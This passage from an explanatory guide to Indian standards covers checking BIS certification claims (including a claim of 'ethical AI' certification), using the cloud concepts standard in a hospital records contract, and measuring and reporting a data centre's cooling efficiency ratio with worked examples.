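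It helps to keep four kinds of assurance apart, especially as BIS uses one of the terms in its own way.

- **Self-declaration** ordinarily means that a supplier vouches for itself. At BIS it is also the name of Scheme II, under which a manufacturer needs a BIS licence before it can rely on its own declaration.
- **Outside verification** means that an independent person checks a particular statement, such as last year's cooling figure. The result is a report on that statement, which says nothing about the rest of the business.
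- **Certification** is a formal decision by a competent body that something meets stated requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Guidelines for Enforcement Activity* (2023) list Scheme III for management systems and Scheme IV for certificates of conformity without a mark.
- **The Standard Mark** is a sign that a licence holder puts on a product or its packaging. The familiar ISI mark belongs to Scheme I. Using any Standard Mark, or a lookalike, without a licence is an offence.

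Only some of these make sense for the February documents.

| Document | Supplier's own statement | Outside verification | BIS certificate or Standard Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud concepts | That a contract or catalogue uses the standard's terms | A reviewer can check that it uses them consistently | No requirements for a service to meet |
| Cooling efficiency ratio | The figure, with the period and measuring points | An auditor can check the meters, data and calculation | Conceivable for the measurement, if BIS set up a scheme; it would not mean that the cooling is efficient |
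| AI ethics in assisted living | An account of how designers used the guidance | A reviewer can compare that account with the product | No requirements for a product to meet |

Section 17(2) creates a difficulty even for a data centre operator that has measured its CER exactly as the standard prescribes. Writing "conforms to IS/ISO/IEC 30134-7" on its website would be a public claim without a certificate, and none of the schemes above appears designed to provide one. Publishing the figure and describing how it was measured is safer. The literal wording of section 17(2) does not cover a statement about the international edition, ISO/IEC 30134-7, or a private report to one customer. How a court would treat either is uncertain, so a company should take legal advice before putting such a statement in an advertisement.

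### Checking a claim to be "BIS certified for ethical AI"

Suppose a care home receives a brochure advertising a fall-detection system as "BIS certified for ethical AI". The manager can test the claim by asking the vendor a few questions.

1. **Which standard, by full number and year?** If the answer is IS/IEC SRD 63416:2023, the claim is already in trouble, because that document is guidance. The same goes for IS/ISO/IEC TR 24368:2022, an overview of ethical concerns. If the answer is IS/ISO/IEC 42001, a genuine certificate may exist, but it would cover how the company manages AI and would not certify the fall detector as ethical.
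2. **Who issued the certificate?** A private certifier's document may be worth something, but it does not make a product "BIS certified". Nor does a receipt for the standard, a place on a BIS committee or a certificate from a BIS training course.
3. **What is the licence or certificate number?** BIS advises state governments to confirm a licence on its portal, manakonline.in, instead of asking bidders for a paper copy. A private buyer should do the same. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Corrigendum* (2026) provides for an initial licence of up to five years, while Lexplosion's *Bureau of India Standards amends the Conformity Assessment Regulations* notes that the fee has been payable annually in advance since 25 February 2026. An expiry date on a printed certificate is therefore weak evidence that the licence is still in force.
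4. **What does it cover?** The company name, site, product and version should match what the vendor is selling. A certificate for the detector's electrical safety, say, would be real and useful but would have nothing to do with ethics.
5. **What did anyone test?** The manager should ask for the report. For a fall detector it ought to show how many falls the system missed, how often it raised false alarms, which residents took part and what happened to their recordings. These results would be worth having even if the certificate turned out to be worthless.

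The brochure's claim cannot be right if the February document is its only basis. The vendor could instead say, for example, "our designers used IS/IEC SRD 63416:2023 as guidance", and attach a record of the decisions they based on it. That wording does not claim conformity, and the care home can check it.

If the vendor persists, the manager can complain to the Bureau of Indian Standards (BIS) through its BIS Care app. BIS guidelines set a target of closing a complaint within 90 days of receiving it. A consumer may also file a complaint in court under section 32 of the Act.

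### Getting the texts and copying them

Under rule 25, BIS publishes its standards and sells copies at prices it sets. Buyers can start with the catalogue search described earlier. ISO and IEC sell the matching international editions, so prices are worth comparing. A buyer who needs proof of the Indian edition, such as for a tender, should get the BIS copy with its national foreword.

BIS owns the copyright in Indian Standards under section 10. Section 11 forbids anyone to publish, reproduce or record any part of a standard without BIS's authorisation, and the fine can reach 5 lakh rupees. The section sets no minimum length for a "part", so a tender should cite the standard and clause number instead of copying the text, and a firm that wants to put extracts in a training manual should ask BIS first. Section 11 also prohibits documents that give the false impression of being or containing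 an Indian Standard. This could include a company's internal "IS cloud code" if it looks like an official standard.

The Act has an exception for an individual who copies a standard for personal use, but the ban on reproduction is in subsection (1), while the exception is in subsection (2), on misleading documents, and is worded to apply only to that subsection. Parliament presumably meant to protect someone who copies a standard for private study. A company that emails one purchased PDF to its whole engineering team should not count on the same protection, and would do better to ask BIS for the price of a multi-user copy.

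## Using the cloud standard to describe and buy a service

IS/ISO/IEC 22123-2:2023, the cloud standard that India notified in February, explains what makes a computing service "cloud", how to classify such services and what to call the parties involved. It is most useful to people writing tenders and contracts. The ISO catalogue lists the international edition as free (ISO/IEC, 2023).

The document is the second of three parts. Part 1 defines the vocabulary, with short notes, and Part 2 explains those terms at more length, with examples. Part 3, the reference architecture, divides each party's work into smaller roles and activities and relates them to the components of a cloud system. It covers what cloud services provide and leaves their design to engineers. The Slovenian standards body, SIST (2026), has issued Part 3 as a European standard, which national bodies across Europe had to adopt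 by October 2026. A company that sells in both Europe and India can therefore describe its services in the same terms.

Part 2 relies on the definitions in Part 1. The second edition of Part 1 (ISO/IEC, 2023) changed the definitions of hybrid cloud and inter-cloud and replaced "peer cloud service provider" with "secondary cloud service provider". Unless BIS has replaced its 2021 edition, a contract should cite ISO/IEC 22123-1:2023 by its international number.

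### What makes a service "cloud"

Part 1 defines cloud computing, roughly, as network access to a shared pool of computing resources that can grow or shrink and that customers set up themselves as needed. Part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) breaks this down into six characteristics.

- Broad network access: people can reach the service from ordinary devices wherever they have a connection.
- Measured service: the provider meters use and can bill for it.
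- Multi-tenancy: separate groups of users share equipment, but no group can reach another's data.
- On-demand self-service: the customer can add capacity with little or no help from the provider's staff.
- Rapid elasticity and scalability: capacity can rise or fall quickly, sometimes automatically.
- Resource pooling: the provider combines its equipment to serve one or more customers, who generally do not know exactly which machines they are using.

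Suppose a firm rents a hospital one server for a fixed annual fee and sends an engineer whenever the hospital needs another disk. Staff may reach the server over the internet, but the arrangement lacks most of the other characteristics, so calling it "cloud" would be hard to justify.

The document sets no threshold for borderline cases and says that the analysis is not always definitive. It recommends a verifiable statement of what each characteristic means, which it says benefits everyone. If a vendor describes its system as "elastic", a hospital could ask how many extra users the system can take, how long it takes to add them and what the maximum is.

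### Types of service and types of cloud

The three capabilities types describe what a customer can do with a service. With the application type, the customer uses the provider's software. With the platform type, it runs its own programs in an environment that the provider maintains. With the infrastructure type, it gets processing, storage or networking and chooses what to install.

Service categories are the familiar "as a service" labels. Software as a service (SaaS), platform as a service (PaaS) and infrastructure as a service (IaaS) each match one capabilities type. An annex lists 18 categories, and several cover more than one type. "Data storage as a service" can range from raw disk space to a managed database with its own user interface, so a buyer learns more from the capabilities type than from the label. The type is also a good first guide to who maintains what. An IaaS customer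 must update its own operating systems and applications, while a SaaS customer leaves nearly all of that to the provider.

Deployment models describe who shares the resources and who controls them. A public cloud is open to almost any customer, and the provider controls it. A single customer uses and controls a private cloud. Organisations with common requirements, such as a group of state hospitals, share a community cloud, and at least one of them controls its resources. A hybrid cloud combines a private cloud with a public one.

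The term "private cloud" needs the most care in a contract. By definition, the customer controls the resources, but Part 2 also describes an off-premises version, or "dedicated cloud", in which the provider owns, manages and operates the equipment. Part 2 says that for the customer, this version is much like a public cloud in many respects. A vendor could honestly sell it as private to a hospital that expected to control the equipment itself. The hospital should ask who administers the machines and whether anyone else uses the spare capacity.

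### A hospital buys a records system

Suppose a hospital group wants a new patient-records system. A software company offers one by subscription and runs it on servers rented from an infrastructure company. The group signs a single contract, with the software company.

| Element | Term | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The records system | SaaS, application capabilities type | The hospital uses the software company's application and controls little beyond some settings |
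| The rented servers | IaaS, infrastructure capabilities type | The software company installs and runs its own software on them |
| The service as offered to hospitals | Public cloud | Other hospitals can subscribe, and the hospital group does not control the resources |
| The link between the two companies | Inter-cloud | One provider builds its service on another's |
| Hospital group | Cloud service customer | It buys and uses the service |
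| Doctors and nurses | Cloud service users | They use it on the customer's behalf |
| Software company | Primary provider, and also a customer | It serves the hospital and buys from the infrastructure company |
| Infrastructure company | Secondary provider | It supplies the service underneath |
| Outside security auditor | Cloud service partner | It supports the others without providing the service |

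The software company has two roles because the standard separates parties from roles, and one party can have several roles. Under a separate set of terms for privacy, the hospital would normally be the "controller" of patients' personal data, because it decides why and how to use the data, and the software company would be a "processor" acting on the hospital's instructions.

These answers would change if the hospital signed different contracts. If it rented the servers itself and installed licensed software on them, it would be an IaaS customer and would have to maintain the operating systems and the application. If it bought public cloud services from both companies and connected them, the arrangement would be "multi-cloud", and Part 1 makes the customer responsible for integration. A hospital that believes it has bought a finished product may discover this only when the two services stop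 working together. It should settle how many contracts to sign, and with whom, before it negotiates anything else.

### From terms to contract questions

The contract should first cover data location, because the hospital may not know that the infrastructure company exists. ISO/IEC note that an inter-cloud arrangement can be invisible to the customer. Cloud customers can usually choose a "region", a geographical area whose equipment is independent of that in other regions, but here the software company chooses it. The contract should name every secondary provider, give the region for live records and for backups, and require the hospital's consent to any change. It should also say whether support staff in other countries can open records, because storing them in Mumbai does not prevent access from abroad.

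Part 1 distinguishes customer data, which the hospital controls, from "cloud service derived data", which the provider controls and which includes logs of who used the service and when. Those logs may be the only evidence that a hospital employee looked up a neighbour's test results. A clause that protects only "customer data" could leave them out, so the contract should give the hospital a right to see the logs and state where the provider keeps them.

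The standard calls the process of leaving a service in an orderly way "reversibility". The provider deletes its copies of the customer's data only after the customer has retrieved the data and told the provider so. Backups stay in place until then in case something goes wrong. The same steps can apply to the infrastructure company, which may hold its own copies. The provider deletes only the derived data that the contract specifies.

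Whether the exported records will be any use is a question of portability. Part 1 defines data portability as moving data easily, without typing it in again, and it separates a format that the new system can decode from data whose meaning the new system understands. An export that gives a blood glucose result as "7.2" with no unit is portable in the first sense and dangerous in practice. Part 2 adds that portability is seldom a matter of possible or impossible, because a customer willing to pay enough can move almost anything. The useful questions are therefore about cost, time and interruption. A workable clause might read:

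> Within 30 days of a request, the supplier will export all cloud service customer data in the agreed format, with field definitions and units. After the hospital confirms that the export is complete, the supplier and its secondary providers will delete their copies within 60 days and certify the deletion.

The periods are only examples. A trial export before the system goes live would test the clause while the hospital still has some bargaining power.

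A buyer should check how the supplier measures availability. A promise of 99.9 per cent allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month, and planned maintenance may not count towards that total. If the servers and the software are each available 99.9 per cent of the time and fail independently, the whole system is available only about 99.8 per cent of the time, which allows about 86 minutes of downtime. The hospital needs one figure for the complete service, measured where doctors use it, and a clause that makes the software company responsible for its secondary providers.

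The vocabulary calls a measurable promise, such as 99.9 per cent availability, a "service level objective", and a descriptive one, such as holding a certain certificate, a "service qualitative objective". It defines "remedy" as compensation for missing a service level objective, so a contract that copies these definitions unchanged might leave the hospital without compensation if the supplier loses its security certificate. The drafter should extend the remedy to both kinds of promise.

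Security responsibilities need their own schedule. According to Part 2, the provider is likely to hold most of them in an application service, while the customer holds many more in an infrastructure service. In this example, the software company is the infrastructure company's customer, so it must secure the operating systems and the application. The hospital must still manage its own staff's accounts. The schedule should list each task and who is responsible for it, as well as who reports an incident to whom and how quickly.

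### Does the standard bring interoperability?

Part 2 does not support the March claims about interoperability. Its two-paragraph clause on the subject defines the term and states that systems typically interact through several interfaces, such as one for the service and another for its administration. The clause specifies no file format or protocol, and the body of the document contains no "shall" requirement for a cloud service.

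Shared concepts help a buyer specify what kind of interoperability it wants. Part 1 of the ISO/IEC standard defines five kinds, and sending a discharge summary from one hospital to another involves all of them. The two systems need a working connection (transport), a file format both can read (syntactic) and agreement on what each field means (semantic). The summary has to end up in the right patient's record, as the sender expected (behavioural), and the transfer has to comply with the law and both hospitals' rules (policy). Every bidder will say yes to a tender that asks only for "interoperability", so a buyer will learn more by asking for each kind separately, with a test.

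ISO/IEC 19941, which the IT ministry had asked for, is the standard that deals directly with this subject. It too is mainly conceptual. ISO/IEC (2017) summarise it as setting out types of interoperability and portability, how they relate, and common terminology. Interoperable Europe's *CAMSS Assessment Summary ISO19941 EIF Scenario v1.0* (2024), an evaluation for European public administrations, goes further and credits the standard with "specific requirements" on the different facets of both. The publishers' summary is probably the safer guide to what a buyer will get. The standard is also ageing, and its catalogue entry (ISO/IEC, 2017) marks it for revision.

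ISO/IEC 17203, a more technical standard, specifies a format for packaging virtual machines, which can help a customer move software between infrastructure providers. In July 2024, the Bureau of Indian Standards listed it as not adopted. For the records themselves, the hospital needs a health-data standard such as HL7 FHIR, which India's national digital health programme, the Ayushman Bharat Digital Mission, uses to exchange records. Neither the cloud concepts document nor ISO/IEC 19941 can replace a health-data standard.

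BIS regards interoperability as unfinished work. In the cloud panel's terms of reference, included in the same July 2024 agenda, it asks members to help write international standards on interoperability between clouds. It lists data portability and "seamless integration" among the challenges those standards must address.

### Does the notification neglect cybersecurity?

The new standards contain little on cybersecurity, as some commentators have objected. None of the 13 titles in the notification's Bureau of Indian Standards schedule is about information security, and Part 2 has only a short clause on the subject, which mostly refers readers to other standards. However, other standards and several binding rules already cover cloud security in India.

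The main Indian Standard here is IS/ISO/IEC 27001, which sets auditable requirements for managing information security. IS/ISO/IEC 27018:2025 covers personal data in public clouds, and one of the March additions covers the physical security of data centres. ISO/IEC 27017 adds controls specific to cloud services, and Part 2 notes that providers can have their ISO/IEC 27001 certification extended to include them. For the contract, ISO/IEC 19086-4 sets out security and privacy components for service level agreements and includes both requirements and guidance, according to *Cloud computing*, a guide from ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency. A buyer should cite this standard by its international number unless a Gazette notice shows that India has adopted it.

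The government rules matter more because they bind people without a contract.

- CERT-In, the national cyber-incident agency, issued directions in April 2022 that require companies, data centres and government bodies to report listed incidents within six hours of noticing them and to keep system logs for 180 days. Cloud providers must also keep records of who their customers are.
- The Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 makes an organisation responsible for personal data even when a contractor processes it, and requires reasonable security safeguards. Under the timetable that the government set in November 2025, these duties take effect in May 2027.
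- The IT ministry runs an approval scheme, known as empanelment, for providers that want to sell cloud services to government. Its testing arm, STQC, audits them. The ministry's terms have included keeping government data in India and holding certification to ISO/IEC 27001, 27017 and 27018.

A state hospital would normally start with the ministry's list of approved providers. A private hospital does not have to, but it can copy the same conditions into its tender. Either should check which service the approval covers. If it covers only the infrastructure company, the software company's code may not have been examined, and a flaw in that code could expose one hospital's patient records to another hospital's staff.

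The six-hour rule also affects the drafting. The hospital has its own duty to report, and it cannot report a breach that its supplier has not disclosed. Giving the software company three days to disclose an incident would be far too slow, so the hospital should ask for notice within an hour or two. To meet that deadline, the software company will need a similar promise from the infrastructure company.

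## Measuring a data centre's cooling efficiency ratio

IS/ISO/IEC 30134-7:2023, the cooling standard that India notified in February, gives data centre operators a common way to calculate the cooling efficiency ratio (CER). A CER of 4 means that the cooling system removes 4 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of heat for every kWh it uses.

The international text is ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Data centres key performance indicators — Part 7* (2023). ISO/IEC charge 100 Swiss francs for it, while the cloud concepts document is free.

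### How the heat gets out

Servers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. Transformers, cables and uninterruptible power supplies (UPS), the battery systems that bridge power cuts, add more heat because they waste some of the electricity they deliver to the servers.

In a typical air-cooled hall, fans push cool air through the servers, and the warmed air passes over coils carrying chilled water. Pumps take the water to a chiller, which works like a large refrigerator. Its compressor moves heat out of the chilled water and into either the outdoor air or a second water circuit. The second circuit usually ends at a cooling tower, where fans blow air through the water and some of the water evaporates, removing heat.

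Liquid cooling brings the coolant to the racks or to metal plates on the chips. Water absorbs heat much better than air, so even fairly warm water can cool a chip. That water can often release its heat outdoors without a compressor. Engineers call this free cooling, although the pumps and fans still need power.

A CER is normally well above 1 because a chiller uses less energy to move heat than the heat itself contains.

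### What the formula counts

The definition is a single division:

> CER = heat removed (kWh) ÷ electricity used for cooling (kWh)

Both figures must cover the same period. For a data centre with its own cooling plant, ISO/IEC split the site's total electricity into IT equipment, losses and cooling. They assume that all the electricity in the first two becomes heat, so the heat load is IT energy plus losses.

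| Item | How it counts |
|---|---|
| Servers, storage and network equipment | Heat, measured by the method in the PUE standard |
| Losses in UPS, batteries, transformers and cables, plus lighting | Heat, if the operator has the data |
| Chillers, pumps, valves and all other cooling components | Cooling energy |
| Extra equipment that distributes reused heat around a building | Left out of cooling energy |
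| Chillers driven by heat instead of electricity | Outside the standard altogether |

ISO/IEC list pumps and the fans of air-handling units as examples of "energy loss", which would put their electricity on the heat side of the ratio. But ISO/IEC also require operators to count the energy used by every component of the cooling infrastructure, including pumps, as cooling energy. An operator who works from electricity meters should count each fan and pump once, as cooling energy. Otherwise the three parts would add up to more than the site's total consumption.

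Heat measured by a meter on the water loop tends to be slightly higher than heat calculated from electricity, because the electricity used by fans inside the hall also reaches the water as heat. A report should state which of the two figures it uses.

Liquid cooling raises another boundary question. A coolant distribution unit is a set of pumps and heat exchangers that supplies liquid to the racks. CENELEC's *Information technology — Data centre facilities and infrastructures — Part 2-3* (2026), a draft from Europe's electrotechnical standards body, treats a unit that serves only one rack as part of the IT equipment. Under that rule, the energy used by the unit's pumps would be added to the heat removed and left out of the cooling energy, and both changes improve the ratio. The draft has no force in India, but an Indian operator with single-rack units still has to choose one treatment and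 should keep to it from year to year.

### Taking the measurement

1. **Draw the boundary.** The operator decides which building or rooms the figure covers, lists every cooling component that serves them, and notes whether the plant also cools anything else.
2. **Meter the electricity.** Every cooling component on the list needs to be behind a meter that records energy in kWh. ISO/IEC do not accept readings of power in kW, which show only the rate at one moment.
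3. **Meter the heat.** On a water loop, this takes a flow meter and two temperature sensors, one on the supply pipe and one on the return. If the loop has redundant pipes, each one needs its own measurement. A hall that draws in outdoor air must also record humidity and anything else that affects how much heat the air can carry.
4. **Record the readings.** The standard leaves their frequency to the operator. It recommends meters that staff can read remotely and that store past data.
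5. **Add up 12 months.** The heat and the electricity must cover the same 12 months. An operator who takes monthly readings can then recalculate the ratio each month for the year just ended.
6. **Report the result** with the details described below.

It is unclear whether an operator may skip the third step. Under the definition, heat is calculated from electricity, but the measurement clause requires operators to measure the coolant. It is safer to install heat meters and use the electrical sum as a check. If the two figures differ by more than the fans and pumps can explain, a sensor is probably faulty or a meter is missing.

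The CENELEC draft is more specific about meter positions and describes three levels of measurement. At the first and simplest, the operator measures heat at one point between the computers and the cooling system, and meters the whole cooling system's energy use. At the second, the operator measures groups of devices separately, such as chillers and free-cooling equipment. At the third, the operator measures heat and energy for each device. The first level is enough to calculate a CER, but the third can show which chiller is lowering it. The draft also recommends heat meters of at least Class 3 accuracy under the European standard EN 1434-1.

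The meters often belong to different departments. Uptime Institute's *Creating a Comprehensive Dashboard* (2025) describes an operator that had publicly promised to cut its emissions and formed a joint team of IT and facilities staff to do it. The team chose the CER to monitor and improve cooling.

If a data centre shares a cooling plant with offices or hospital wards, its cooling energy is the share of the plant's electricity used to remove the data centre's heat. Suppose the plant removes 17.5 gigawatt-hours (GWh, millions of kWh) of heat a year from the whole building and uses 5.0 GWh of electricity, a ratio of heat removed to electricity used of 3.5. If 10.5 GWh of that heat comes from the data centre, its share of the electricity is 3.0 GWh. This assumes that every unit of heat takes the same amount of electricity to remove, which is only roughly true because wards may need colder water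 than servers do.

### The heat in a water loop

Warming a cubic metre of water by 1 °C takes about 1.16 kWh. The heat that a loop carries away is therefore:

> Heat (kWh) = 1.16 × volume of water (m³) × temperature difference (°C)

STT GDC India (2026), a data centre operator, shows a chilled-water loop in which water reaches the cooling units between the racks at 18 °C and returns at 24 °C. Each cubic metre of water warms by 6 °C and so carries away about 7 kWh of heat. At a steady flow of 172 cubic metres an hour, the loop would remove about 1,200 kWh an hour, or 10.5 GWh a year.

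Flows and temperatures change constantly, so operators have to calculate the heat removed in each short interval and then add up the results. Annual averages can give the wrong answer. Suppose 100 cubic metres pass in one hour with a temperature difference of 8 °C, and 200 pass in the next with a difference of 4 °C. The cooling system removes 928 kWh of heat in each hour, or 1,856 kWh in total. Multiplying the average flow by the average difference gives 2,088 kWh, 12.5 per cent too high.

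The small temperature difference also makes the result sensitive to sensor error. If one sensor reads 0.3 °C too high and the other 0.3 °C too low, a true difference of 6 °C is measured as 6.6 °C, and a CER of 3.5 is calculated as 3.85. Matched pairs of sensors and regular calibration reduce this risk.

The figure of 1.16 applies to plain water. Many liquid-cooling loops contain glycol, which protects against corrosion and freezing but lowers the heat each litre can carry. An operator who leaves the meter set for water will overstate the heat in these loops, so ISO/IEC require operators to measure the coolant's heat capacity as well as its volume.

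### A worked year

A hypothetical data centre's IT equipment uses 10 GWh in a year. UPS units and cables inside the cooled space lose another 0.5 GWh as heat.

| Part of the site | GWh in the year |
|---|---|
| IT equipment | 10.0 |
| Losses in the cooled space | 0.5 |
| **Heat to remove** | **10.5** |
| Chillers | 2.2 |
| Pumps | 0.3 |
| Fans in the hall | 0.35 |
| Cooling tower fans | 0.15 |
| **Cooling energy** | **3.0** |

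The CER is 10.5 ÷ 3.0 = 3.5. A heat meter would also measure the 0.35 GWh of heat from the fans in the hall, raising the metered ratio to about 3.6.

The example places all the losses in the cooled space, but the standard's formula counts losses anywhere within the data centre's boundary. If a transformer in an open yard lost a further 0.3 GWh, the calculated heat would rise to 10.8 GWh and the CER to 3.6, even though the wind, not the cooling system, had removed the extra heat. A heat meter would not count that heat. An operator with no data on losses would use 10 GWh of heat and get a CER of 3.3, which makes the cooling look less efficient than it is.

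Raising the CER from 3.5 to 5 would cut cooling energy from 3.0 to 2.1 GWh. Cooling would use 30 per cent less electricity, but the whole site would use only about 7 per cent less, 12.6 GWh instead of 13.5. At an assumed price of 8 rupees per kWh, the saving would be 72 lakh (7.2 million) rupees a year.

The same increase in CER saves more energy when the ratio is low. For the same 10.5 GWh of heat, going from a CER of 2 to 3 saves 1.75 GWh, while going from 8 to 9 saves about 0.15 GWh. An operator with several sites will usually save most by starting with the one with the lowest CER.

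### Reporting the result

ISO/IEC require any report of a CER to include the data centre's name, the value and the end date of the measurement period. A public report must also include contact information, the location (a region is enough) and whether the cooling plant is dedicated or shared. The operator must keep supporting evidence to show on request, and should report the site's PUE alongside the CER.

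A public statement for the example might read:

> Example Hosting's Building 2 in Tamil Nadu had a cooling efficiency ratio (CER) of 3.6 for the 12 months to 31 March 2026. The building has a dedicated cooling plant, and heat was metered on the chilled-water loop. IT load averaged 1.1 MW against a capacity of 1.9 MW, and PUE was 1.35.

The method of measuring heat and the comparison of load with capacity are additions that help a reader judge the figure.

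The standard calls a CER "interim" if it covers less than a full year. The cooling performance ratio compares heat and electrical power at one moment, both in kW. A live dashboard may well show this ratio, so a vendor who quotes 6 on a cool morning may be giving an accurate reading that is not the site's CER.

### How the figure can mislead

The easiest way to inflate the ratio is to leave equipment out of the calculation. In the worked example, counting only the chillers' electricity gives 10.5 ÷ 2.2, or 4.8. Leaving out only the fans in the hall gives 4.0. Such omissions are hard to spot from outside, so a buyer should ask for the list of metered components.

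Chiller brochures can also lead readers to overestimate a data centre's cooling efficiency ratio (CER), because manufacturers rate the chiller alone. *Accelerating Energy Efficiency in Indian Data Centers*, a set of slides Berkeley Lab prepared for India's 2017 building energy code, gives a vendor figure of 4.7 for the coefficient of performance of small water-cooled screw chillers. This is the heat a chiller removes divided by the electricity it uses. Once pumps and fans are included, a plant using such a chiller could easily have a CER near 3.5.

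The ratio also varies with the season. If the example site removes 3.5 GWh of heat with 0.7 GWh of electricity in the four coolest months, and 7.0 GWh with 2.3 GWh in the other eight, its ratio is 5.0 in the cool months and 3.0 in the rest of the year. Only data for the full 12 months give the annual ratio of 3.5. This is calculated by dividing the year's total heat by the year's total electricity, not by averaging the 12 monthly ratios.

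A half-empty data centre often has a poor ratio even if it is well designed. If the IT load, losses and chillers' electricity use in the example all halved, but the pumps and fans ran at the same speed, the site would remove 5.25 GWh of heat using 1.9 GWh of electricity, giving a CER of 2.8. Variable-speed pumps and fans would reduce the drop. The chillers may also reduce it, because those in the Berkeley Lab slides score 5.8 on a rating that averages several loads, against 4.7 at full load. The CENELEC draft requires designers to calculate the CER at several loads, such as 10, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent. A buyer comparing two proposed buildings should ask for the CER at the load expected in each of the first few years.

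Load can even change which design is more efficient. *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (2026) compares a warm-water and a chilled-water design for liquid cooling in a simulation of a site in Tampa, Florida, where summers are hot and humid. The warm-water system was less efficient for 785 hours of the year, all of them in cool, dry weather with the IT load at its minimum of 25 per cent. This was partly because its chiller for the room air was a less efficient type. The difference was always small, but an acceptance test in those conditions would have favoured the chilled-water design, even though it was less efficient for most of the year.

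An operator can also get a better ratio by reporting only the best building on a campus. Suppose two buildings each produce 10.5 GWh of heat. The new one uses 2.1 GWh for cooling and the old one uses 4.2 GWh, so their CERs are 5.0 and 2.5, and the campus as a whole has a CER of 3.3. If the operator claimed a CER of 5.0 for its data centre, that would be true of the new building but would badly mislead a customer whose servers are in the old one.

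A site that buys chilled water from a district plant raises a similar problem, because most of the electricity for cooling is used somewhere else. ISO/IEC limit the ratio to infrastructure within the data centre's boundary. Read literally, that could give such a site a very high CER, because the calculation would count little more than the electricity used by its own pumps and fans. Any fair comparison would include the supplier's electricity.

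Even a correctly calculated CER can improve when a data centre wastes electricity, because it measures how efficiently the plant removes heat, regardless of whether the heat needed to be produced. Suppose the operator in the example leaves old servers running idle, adding 2 GWh of heat a year. If the chillers' electricity use rises in proportion while that of the pumps and fans stays the same, cooling energy rises to 3.4 GWh. The CER improves from 3.5 to 3.7, although the site uses 2.4 GWh more electricity for no useful work.

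### Is there a pass mark?

According to its introduction, the published edition of the ISO/IEC standard for the cooling efficiency ratio "does not specify limits or targets". Europe has its own standard for the ratio, CENELEC's *Information technology — Data centre facilities and infrastructures — Part 4-7* (2020), which belongs to a series that also sets no limits or targets.

Other schemes can add a threshold. The Blue Angel, Germany's environmental label, requires a CER above 9 from data centres that open from 2024 onwards. Radgen, Schuckert and colleagues (2025), in *Aufbau eines Registers für Rechenzentren in Deutschland*, used that threshold to design an energy label for the German Environment Agency. Their scale rises linearly from 0 points at a CER of 1 to 100 points at a CER of 9. The example site would get 31 points, rising to 50 if it reached a CER of 5. Because the scale is linear,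 an improvement from 8 to 9 earns as many points as one from 2 to 3, even though the improvement from 2 to 3 saves about 12 times as much electricity.

A cooling efficiency ratio of 9 would be a poor pass mark for India. A plant that ran a chiller with a coefficient of performance of 4.7 all year could not reach it, even if its pumps and fans used no electricity. Reaching 9 with ordinary chillers takes many hours of free cooling, which is far easier in Hamburg than in Chennai.

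Radgen and colleagues recommend comparing similar data centres, which they group by type of operator, availability class, size and climate. Their warmest climate band covers everywhere with more than 200 cooling degree days, a measure of how far and for how long outdoor temperatures exceed the level at which buildings need cooling. Nearly every large Indian city would fall into this band, so an Indian scheme would need finer divisions.

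### What sites achieve in practice

Few measured CER figures exist, especially for hot climates. According to *Estimating data center water use* (2026), analysts typically assess cooling designs by PUE and water usage effectiveness instead. The German label's designers could draw on surveys of operators for PUE, including one of more than 500, but they lacked comparable data for the CER and had to build its scale from a theoretical minimum and the Blue Angel's threshold.

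The best evidence from hot places concerns the choice of cooling equipment. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026), a review, cites measurements from Phoenix, Arizona, where water-cooled chillers used less energy than air-cooled ones but more water. It also reports that evaporative cooling commonly cuts peak summer power demand for cooling by 25 to 35 per cent compared with dry cooling. For the same heat removed, a cut of that size would raise the CER by a third to a half in those hours. The annual CER would rise by less, because the advantage is largest on the hottest days.

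Warmer water could make a bigger difference, based on computer modelling. *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (2026) used weather data from 57 cities in 19 climate zones to estimate how often liquid-cooled sites could do without compressors. With evaporative cooling and water entering the racks at 33 °C, free cooling covered more than 99.5 per cent of the year in every zone. A plant that almost never runs a compressor should have a much higher CER than one that supplies water at 18 °C. These results are calculated, though, and a real site may still need chillers for equipment that is not liquid-cooled. The temperatures are realistic for India, since the STT GDC India brochure also shows cooling water at 32 °C and 42 °C.

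India's climates differ too much for a single national benchmark. GopalaKrishnan, who runs the Indian arm of the green building certification body GBCI, contrasts Noida and Chennai in *Cooling a Data Centre in Chennai Is Not the Same* (2026). Summer temperatures approach 48 °C in Noida, near Delhi, while Chennai's main reservoirs almost emptied in 2019. An operator in Chennai might reasonably choose air-cooled chillers to save water and accept a lower CER.

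Until Indian operators publish measured figures, the most reliable comparison is between the same site's ratios in different years, but the operator should check whether the load, weather or temperature settings changed between the two years. If none did and the ratio has fallen from 3.5 to 3.2, something in the plant probably needs attention, such as a fouled heat exchanger, a stuck valve or a pump running too fast.

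## Reading cooling efficiency with power, water and carbon figures

The cooling efficiency ratio (CER) measures only the efficiency of a data centre's cooling plant, so it cannot show which of two sites uses less electricity or water, or causes fewer carbon emissions. Suppose two sites each run IT equipment that uses 10 GWh a year. The first has a CER of 5, but its old UPS units lose 1.5 GWh as heat. The second has a CER of 3.5, and its UPS units lose 0.5 GWh. If each site uses another 0.3 GWh for offices, outdoor lighting and other needs, the first uses 14.1 GWh in total and the second 13.8 GWh. The first site uses more electricity despite its more efficient cooling, because its UPS units waste more power and its cooling plant has to remove the extra heat.

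### The other indicators

The Bureau of Indian Standards lists seven more indicators in the same series, each with its own standard.

| Indicator | Calculation | Indian Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Power usage effectiveness (PUE) | Total data centre energy ÷ IT energy | IS/ISO/IEC 30134-2:2016 |
| Water usage effectiveness (WUE) | Litres of water used ÷ IT energy in kWh | IS/ISO/IEC 30134-9:2022 |
| Carbon usage effectiveness (CUE) | Kilograms of carbon dioxide from the site's energy use ÷ IT energy in kWh | IS/ISO/IEC 30134-8:2022 |
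| Renewable energy factor (REF) | Renewable energy used ÷ total data centre energy | IS/ISO/IEC 30134-3:2016 |
| Energy reuse factor (ERF) | Energy reused outside the data centre, such as heat for a nearby building ÷ total data centre energy | IS/ISO/IEC 30134-6:2021 |
| Server energy efficiency (ITEEsv) | Servers' combined maximum performance ÷ their combined maximum power | IS/ISO/IEC 30134-4:2017 |
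| Server utilisation (ITEUsv) | Average share of the servers' processing capacity in use | IS/ISO/IEC 30134-5:2017 |

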